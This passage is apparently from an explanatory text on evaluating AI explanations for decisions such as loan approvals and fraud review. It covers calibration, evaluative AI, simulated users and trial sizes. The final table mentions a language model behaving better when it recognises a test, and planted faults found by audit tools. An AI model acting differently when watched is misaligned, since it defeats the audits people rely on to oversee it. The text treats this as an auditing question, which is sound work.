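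Independent access would let a regulator, or an expert acting for the applicant, choose which tests to run on the model. They could change the postcode alone, as the developer did with the North Street branch, and see which decisions changed. They could also try several comparison groups and see whether the main reasons stayed the same. Before running these tests, they would need to rerun some of the lender's recorded decisions to confirm that they had the model that refused her. The lender could protect its trade secrets by giving access only to people who must keep them confidential.

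An interpretable model makes these checks much easier, and the lender can no longer misdescribe the calculation without someone noticing. The conflict remains, though, because the lender still chooses the inputs and the cut-off, and if many rules are equally accurate, it can pick the most profitable one.

### A prediction with a calibrated confidence

An officer who only has to decide whether to follow a recommendation may need nothing more than the probability that it is right. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its record, so that 80% of the recommendations it makes with 80% confidence turn out to be correct. Suppose the lender's network gives these results on 1,000 applications:

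| Stated confidence | Applications | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 |
| 60% | 300 | 180 |

The network is right on 800 applications. An officer who is right 70% of the time in every group should follow the network in the groups where it is right 95% and 80% of the time. In the group where it is right 60% of the time, she should use her own judgement, and will get 210 applications right instead of the network's 180. Together they will be right on 830, although she knows nothing about how the network works.

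If the network were overconfident and gave 90% for the last group, the officer would follow its recommendations there too, and the 30 extra correct decisions would be lost. The lender can correct this without changing the network's recommendations by checking its figures against past outcomes and displaying 60% whenever the network outputs 90%.

Calibration describes groups of cases, so it can hide differences within them. Suppose half of the 300 applicants in the 80% group are salaried and half are self-employed, and the network is right on 135 of the salaried and 105 of the self-employed. The 80% is correct overall, but it should be 90% for salaried applicants and 70% for self-employed ones. Calibration can also fail when the cases change. The COVID-19 detectors that relied on lettering in the X-rays could have been well calibrated on images from their original sources but badly overconfident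 at a new hospital.

*First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which showing a model's confidence helped people trust it to the right degree. Such trust doesn't guarantee better decisions, but in the product-review experiments no explanation significantly improved on showing confidence alone. The physicians diagnosing skin disease and the screeners at MIT Solve also did at least as well with predictions alone as with written rationales.

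A confidence figure is less helpful when the officer has information of her own. If she knows that an applicant has just changed jobs, she can't tell from a figure of 80% whether the network has already taken this into account. The figure also doesn't help the applicant contest a refusal, since the network's confidence can be high even when it has used the wrong amount for the applicant's debt.

### Evidence for each option instead of a recommendation

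Miller thinks recommendations are part of the problem, because people fixate on the one they see and the explanation then gives reasons for it. He proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against whichever option the person is considering and usually makes no recommendation.

In his example, a doctor is choosing among seven possible diagnoses for a skin lesion. The software narrows these to three, and the doctor picks one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the software lists the lesion's location on the back, its colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then examine the other two diagnoses in the same way.

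Miller draws on a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who formed an early opinion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Trainees who kept an open mind about every option did little better than those who fixated on their first idea. He also reports that all but three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred an adviser who gives feedback on their ideas to one who gives an answer and justifies it. Their preference is weak evidence that such feedback improves decisions, since people in the experiments on cognitive forcing did best with the designs they liked least.

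One way to measure the evidence is its weight. For an option h and a fact x about the case, this is:

weight of evidence = log [ P(x given h) ÷ P(x given not h) ]

Suppose 30% of past borrowers who repaid had a recently opened account, compared with 60% of those who defaulted. For an applicant with a new account, the weight for "will repay" is log(0.5), or about −0.69, and the weight for "will default" is +0.69. With only two options, evidence for one is always evidence against the other, so a loan officer would learn little more from these weights than from a feature attribution. The approach is more useful when there are several options, as in the skin example.

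*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments where lay people judged whether a house's price was low, medium or high. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for all three price bands without a prediction.

The third group made more accurate decisions than either of the others. They relied on the model less when it was wrong than people who saw its recommendation, but they also missed slightly more of its correct answers. But they had evidence about three options while the other groups had evidence about one, which could explain their higher accuracy. They could also have inferred the hidden prediction. The three bands were equally common in the model's data, so the model's prediction was the band with the most evidence in its favour. A fourth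 group that saw both the recommendation and all of the evidence would show whether withholding the recommendation matters.

People in the third group also paid more attention to the evidence than to what they already knew about houses. That may be sensible for lay people, but Miller wants evaluative AI to make better use of expertise, and these experiments couldn't test whether it does.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions. Its participants had to request the evidence and made little use of it, which may be why the results differ. Miller had warned that people who ignore explanations might also ignore evidence. Prompting people to think about the evidence could help. *First Impressions* cites work by Li and colleagues in which combining explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made diabetes predictions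 more accurate.

Evaluative AI can still use explanation methods. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, presents it as a new use for explanations, and Miller expects attributions and similar cases to supply much of the evidence. Its main drawback is the time it takes the reader. Miller recommends it for serious, infrequent decisions by people who will be accountable for the result, so it suits a difficult diagnosis better than a queue of small loan applications.

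### Giving the case to the person or the machine

For that queue, the lender could stop asking officers to weigh the network's advice and have either the network or an officer decide each application alone. It should send an application to an officer only if

(h − c) × L > k

Here h is the officer's chance of being right about applications of this kind, c is the network's, L is the cost of a wrong decision and k is the cost of the officer's time. Suppose a wrong decision costs $500 and a review costs $20. In the 60% confidence group, the officer's advantage of 10 percentage points is worth $50 per application, which is more than the review costs, so she should decide. In the 80% group, the network is more accurate, so it should decide even if her time is free. The lender still gets 830 correct decisions, but the officer reads 300 applications instead of 1,000.

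Nobody needs an explanation to make these decisions, because no one weighs the network's advice on the cases it handles. The officer doesn't have to see its recommendations on her cases, where they are less reliable than her own judgement. She might do better by using both, but in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone.

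Estimating h is difficult. An officer who is right about 70% of all applications may be right about only 62% of those that are hard for the network. Her advantage is then worth $10, less than the cost of her time, so the network should decide those too. To estimate h, the lender needs officers' unaided decisions on similar applications with known outcomes, but it doesn't know the outcomes for people it refused. It also needs to repeat the measurement, because officers who see only difficult cases may get better at them or lose their sense of what an ordinary application looks like.

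Automation may also save less than the lender expects. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a study by Bianchi and Brière of software that alerts investors when their portfolios drift too far from their targets. Letting investors decide whether to follow its recommendations cost very little compared with adjusting the portfolios automatically. When the cost is that small, people can keep control simply because they value it.

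The applicant still needs reasons when an officer is no longer involved in the decision. Her legal claim to them may even be stronger, because the European ruling on credit assessments concerned an automated decision.

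## How to choose a method for a given task

The lender could show its loan officers a SHAP chart, similar past cases, a written rationale or only a confidence figure. Testing every option on real officers would be slow and expensive, but a series of checks, starting with the cheapest, can rule most of them out:

1. Name the decision and the person who makes it. "Helping officers understand the network" is too vague to test. "Approving or refusing an application after seeing the network's recommendation" has outcomes that the lender can score.
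2. Check that better information could change the decision. The theoretic and human-complementary values need only past applications and some unaided decisions. If either is close to zero, an explanation is probably not worth testing.
3. Write down the question the officer needs answered. "Has the network missed something about this applicant?" and "Why is her score below average?" call for different information.
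4. Discard the methods that can't answer it. An officer who wants to know what a smaller debt would do to the score shouldn't get a SHAP chart, since the impossibility theorems show that its numbers don't guarantee even the direction of the change.
5. Check that the officer can understand the output and test it. The lender could show a few officers some old applications, including some with wrong recommendations, and ask what they would do and why. A reference to a payslip on file gives them something to check, but a vague remark about the applicant's stability doesn't.
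6. Name the cheapest rival, such as a calibrated confidence figure, a readable rule or one sentence about where the network is weak. Comparing an explanation with no help at all would credit it with benefits that the rival provides for less.
7. Simulate the task with a program in place of the officer, to remove options that contain too little useful information.
8. Run a trial with real officers, since people may ignore or misread information that a program can use.
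9. Keep measuring after deployment, because the applicants, the network and the officers' habits all change.

### Starting from the reader's question

Liao and Varshney recommend that designers interview users and collect their questions before looking for explanation techniques. Developers who skip the interviews tend to start from a tool they already know.

Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues observed this in two experiments with 194 graduate students, reported in *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025). The students designed explanations for a hypothetical device that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. They had to explain both the device as a whole and a single diagnosis. Many had worked or interned as data scientists or software engineers, but they had no special training in explaining models to the public.

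In the first experiment, 124 students received a written policy on transparency. The policy was either a short statement or a detailed list of requirements, and its stated purpose also varied. These differences had little effect. In the second experiment, 70 students wrote for nurses and patients, and their grades depended on following the detailed policy. Compliance rose on most requirements, but the explanations were hardly easier to understand. The researchers judged that 88% of the explanations for patients in the first experiment, and 86% in the second, required expertise in machine learning.

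Nearly every student in the first experiment marked the parts of the eye image that most influenced the model's output, usually with a standard software library, and many didn't explain what the marks meant. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Across both experiments, only four explanations for patients met the policy's requirement of an eighth-grade reading level. A better explanation named the disease, described it in plain words and urged the patient to see an eye specialist. A patient with that result needs to know these things, and explaining them doesn't require an attribution method.

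Nahar and colleagues themselves judged the explanations and didn't test them on nurses or patients. The students also lacked the medical colleagues that a company would have. Still, students in the first experiment often claimed to have followed the policy when they plainly hadn't. The lender should therefore ask its officers, as well as its developers, whether an explanation makes sense.

Frameworks for choosing explanations need testing too. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes one in which an explanation's value depends on the person, the situation and the mental effort involved. Lay people rated six styles of explanation in written scenarios about decisions such as loans and medical diagnoses, and their preferences varied with the person and the context. Explanations that contrast an outcome with an alternative were neither the most popular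 nor the easiest to understand overall, although many researchers think people naturally prefer them.

This is a good reason to ask the intended readers, but their ratings can't show whether the framework leads to better decisions. The 2026 framework of Guo, Ustun and Hullman is about decisions, but they applied it to earlier experiments whose results they already knew. A fair test would randomly assign some design teams to use a framework, then compare how well people decide with each team's explanations. The policy experiments tested a different kind of guidance, but their results suggest that a written framework might not change what developers build.

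### Simulated users

Before recruiting anyone, a researcher can train a program to do the user's task. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, do this in three steps:

1. They collect examples that contain exactly what a person would see, such as the case, the prediction and the explanation, along with the right answer to the user's question.
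2. They train a program on some of the examples to give the right answer.
3. They test it on the remaining examples, and repeat the process for each kind of explanation.

If the program does much better with one kind of explanation than with another, the first probably contains more information relevant to the question.

In one of their tasks, a program had to determine whether raising a particular feature would raise a model's output. The examples came from many models, so the program couldn't succeed by memorising a single model. The researchers then gave the same task to people on a crowdwork site, using made-up furniture prices. Each person saw an item's height, length and price and had to say whether a greater length would raise the price. Most also saw an importance score for each measurement. Everyone answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it.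 Each group had 20 people.

| Explanation | Program's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Interpretable model with one curve per feature | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% |

LIME fits a line near the case, so its weight for length usually gives the direction of the change. The program needed only four training examples to reach 92.9% with LIME. People who saw SHAP values did no better than chance. Results varied widely among people who saw LIME's weights, because only some worked out how to use them.

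SHAP worked better than LIME for detecting a fault in a model's training data. In the faulty datasets, the average age replaced the true ages of some high earners. Given explanations of 1,000 predictions, the program identified whether a dataset had the fault with 100% accuracy using SHAP and 76% using LIME. People looking at charts of these explanations were right 67% of the time with SHAP and 48% with LIME. The researchers also used the simulation to help decide how many explanations to show people. The program's accuracy with SHAP fell to 84% when it had explanations of only ten predictions, and to 63% with only one.

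On a third task, predicting a model's output, the program did best with LIME, as people had in an earlier experiment. The agreement on all three tasks is encouraging, but the program's accuracy isn't a forecast of people's accuracy. Chen and colleagues warn that small differences between methods may not carry over to people.

A simulation also misses problems with how people read an explanation. In pilot tests, people struggled when an item had three or more features. A fuller definition of "importance score" made matters worse, because many took a positive score for length to mean that a longer item would cost more. A simulation can even favour a misleading explanation. An explanation that always gave the wrong direction would get a perfect score, because the program would learn to reverse it, but people who took it at face value would get every answer wrong.

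Simulation is better suited to questions about the model than to questions about the world, such as whether an applicant will repay. A well-trained program that already has the application and the network's score may, like the ideal reasoner, gain nothing from a SHAP chart, even if the chart would help a person. The lender therefore shouldn't discard SHAP just because it doesn't help the program.

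### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

A trial with professionals can still mislead if the task differs from their real job. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) had three fraud analysts review orders from an online retailer. The retailer's software approves the safest orders and declines the riskiest, and analysts decide most of those in between. In the experiment, they judged 200 orders from the order details alone and 200 with the model's risk score added. They then judged 300 with each of three attribution methods added to the score: SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, which is designed for tree ensembles. Half the orders were fraudulent.

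Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the work with the same analysts, who saw orders they hadn't reviewed before. The researchers made several changes to bring the experiment closer to the job:

- Fraudulent orders made up 15% of the total, as they do among the orders that analysts really review.
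- Analysts could pass an order to a senior colleague instead of approving or declining it.
- The main measure of correct decisions was lost revenue instead of accuracy.
- Analysts judged 500 orders in each condition.
- Two extra conditions used meaningless explanations. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the number of cents in the price.

These are the results of both studies:

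| Analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per order, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per order, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 60 | 76.6% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 45 | 82.2% | 51 | 8.9% |
| The same, with SHAP | 59.7% | 46 | 81.9% | 67 | 9.7% |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 | 80.9% | 66 | 10.0% |
| The same, with LIME | 58.6% | 50 | 83.2% | 58 | 11.6% |
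| The same, with random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56 | 9.0% |
| The same, with irrelevant details | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 62 | 9.7% |

In the first study, seeing the model's score made analysts faster but less accurate, and adding explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. However, none of the gains over the score alone was statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues had chosen the sample size to detect a difference of 15 points, but the three explanation methods were within about 3 points of one another.

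In the second study, explanations brought no significant improvement over the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The real explanations did no better than the meaningless ones, although analysts rated the information much lower when the explanations were meaningless. Analysts said they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone, but their decisions were no better.

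The measure of lost revenue depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that declining a legitimate order costs 0.8 times its value, in lost sales and lost customers, and that approving a fraudulent one costs 3 times its value. A legitimate order is worth 4 times its value, including future purchases:

revenue lost = (0.8 × legitimate orders declined + 3 × fraudulent orders approved) ÷ (4 × all legitimate orders)

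Each term is the total dollar value of those orders. Suppose 15 of 100 orders are fraudulent, and every order is for $100. An analyst who approves 8 fraudulent orders and declines 10 legitimate ones is right 82% of the time and loses 9.4% of the possible revenue. An analyst who approves 10 fraudulent orders and declines 6 legitimate ones is right 84% of the time but loses 10.2%. An analyst who approves every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition, but would lose 13.2%. In the real results, analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest loss, though their higher loss could be due to chance.

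Because the researchers changed everything at once, nobody can say exactly how much each change mattered, but the fraud rate probably explains much of the rise in accuracy between the studies. Analysts who are used to seeing little fraud will tend to approve orders, and approving every order would have been right only 50% of the time in the first study.

The new measure changed the conclusion about the score. In the second study, the score raised accuracy by nearly six points but barely reduced lost revenue, because it mainly kept analysts from declining legitimate orders. It also saved 28 seconds per order, about 22 of them because analysts passed fewer orders to senior colleagues. The researchers counted each order passed on as ten extra minutes.

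Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy in the second study either, so the new measure can't be the only reason they brought no benefit. In the first study, Jesus and colleagues reported no significant gain in accuracy from explanations over the score alone, and the apparent gain may have been chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues nevertheless write that the first study attributed a significant gain to explanations, and they call the two studies' conclusions drastically different. The studies contradict each other most clearly on the score, which reduced accuracy in one and increased it in the other.

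Even the second study doesn't rule out a small benefit. With 500 orders per condition, a difference of almost five points in accuracy could be due to chance. Both studies also introduced the score and the explanations in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. In the second study, the analysts saw the SHAP explanations first and the meaningless ones last, and by then they may have learned to ignore explanations.

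### How many people a trial needs

The number of people needed rises quickly as the expected benefit gets smaller. For a comparison of two groups, it is approximately:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the standardised difference the trial should detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d (80% power). For Haag's average effect of 0.09, the trial needs 15.7 ÷ 0.0081, or about 1,900 people per group, if each person gives one measurement, which is their score on a whole test.

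Giving each person several tests reduces the number, but not in proportion, because someone who is good at the task will do well on all of them. If r is the correlation between a person's scores on any two tests, and everyone takes m tests, the number of people is multiplied by:

[1 + (m − 1) × r] ÷ m

With a correlation of 0.5, giving each person four tests reduces the required sample from about 1,900 to 1,200 people per group. More tests reduce it further, but never below half the original number.

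A more efficient design has each person work both with and without explanations, in random order, and compares their scores in the two conditions, so differences in general ability cancel out. With the same correlation, the trial needs about 970 people in total if each takes one test per condition, or 97 if each takes ten per condition.

This calculation assumes that explanations help everyone about equally and that nothing carries over between conditions. But an officer who learns from an explanation that the network performs poorly on the self-employed will still remember it after the explanations are gone. More cases also can't make up for having very few people. The three fraud analysts made thousands of decisions, but the results may not apply to analysts elsewhere.

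Ranking explanation methods requires even larger trials. In Haag's comparison of explanation types, attributions and examples differed by 0.04 standard deviations, and detecting a difference that small would take nearly 10,000 people per group. With 20 people per group, a trial reaches 80% power only for differences of about 0.9 or more. If five equally good methods were each tested on 20 people, the highest-scoring method would beat the lowest-scoring one by about half a standard deviation on average, just by chance.

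The difference between LIME and SHAP was about 1.3 standard deviations, large enough for Chen and colleagues to detect with 20 people per group. Only LIME contained a usable answer to the question participants were asked. A lender can often spot a difference this large without a trial, by checking which methods answer the loan officer's question. If two methods both answer it, the lender should use the cheaper one unless it can afford a large trial.

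The lender should also decide in advance how large a gain would justify the cost. Suppose officers' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, and explanations are worth paying for only if they raise scores by at least 3 points. Detecting a gain of that size, 0.25 standard deviations, would require about 250 officers per group. With the more efficient design and a correlation of 0.5, 25 officers would be enough if each took five tests with explanations and five without.

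### Measuring after deployment

The fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that in their real job they regularly got feedback on their performance and on particular mistakes, but the experiment did not include this. With feedback, they might learn to use explanations better, or to ignore them sooner. Their goals also change with the season and the client, so an explanation that helps in a quiet month may take too long to read around Black Friday.

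The lender can watch for such changes by hiding the explanation on a small, random share of applications. It should compare how often officers follow right and wrong recommendations, and how long they take, with and without the explanation. For approved loans, missed payments can give an early sign of which recommendations were wrong. The lender should repeat the comparison whenever it retrains the network, and remove the explanation if the benefit disappears.

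### First choices for five decisions

The first choices below are starting points based on the evidence so far. The last column gives a finding that should make someone switch to the rival method.

| Decision | First choice | Rival | Switch if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor weighs a model's advice | The prediction with a calibrated confidence | A heatmap or rationale that points to evidence she can check | Doctors in a trial on similar patients make better decisions with the rival, including when the advice is wrong |
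| A refused applicant decides what to change | The main reasons for the refusal, and realistic changes that would lead to approval | A readable scoring rule | A readable rule predicts repayment about as well as the lender's model |
| A developer looks for a shortcut | Error rates by subgroup, then altered inputs | Heatmaps or counterfactual images | Performance falls on new data, and no subgroup or suspected feature accounts for it |
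| An auditor investigates a language model | Many varied prompts written by a second language model | Tools that examine the model's internals | The model behaves better when it recognises a test, or the tools find planted faults that the prompts miss |
| A manager decides whether to release a model | Error rates on recent cases from the place of use, and a trial with the staff who will use it | A summary of how the model uses each feature | Reviewers who see the summary reject more faulty models without rejecting more sound ones |
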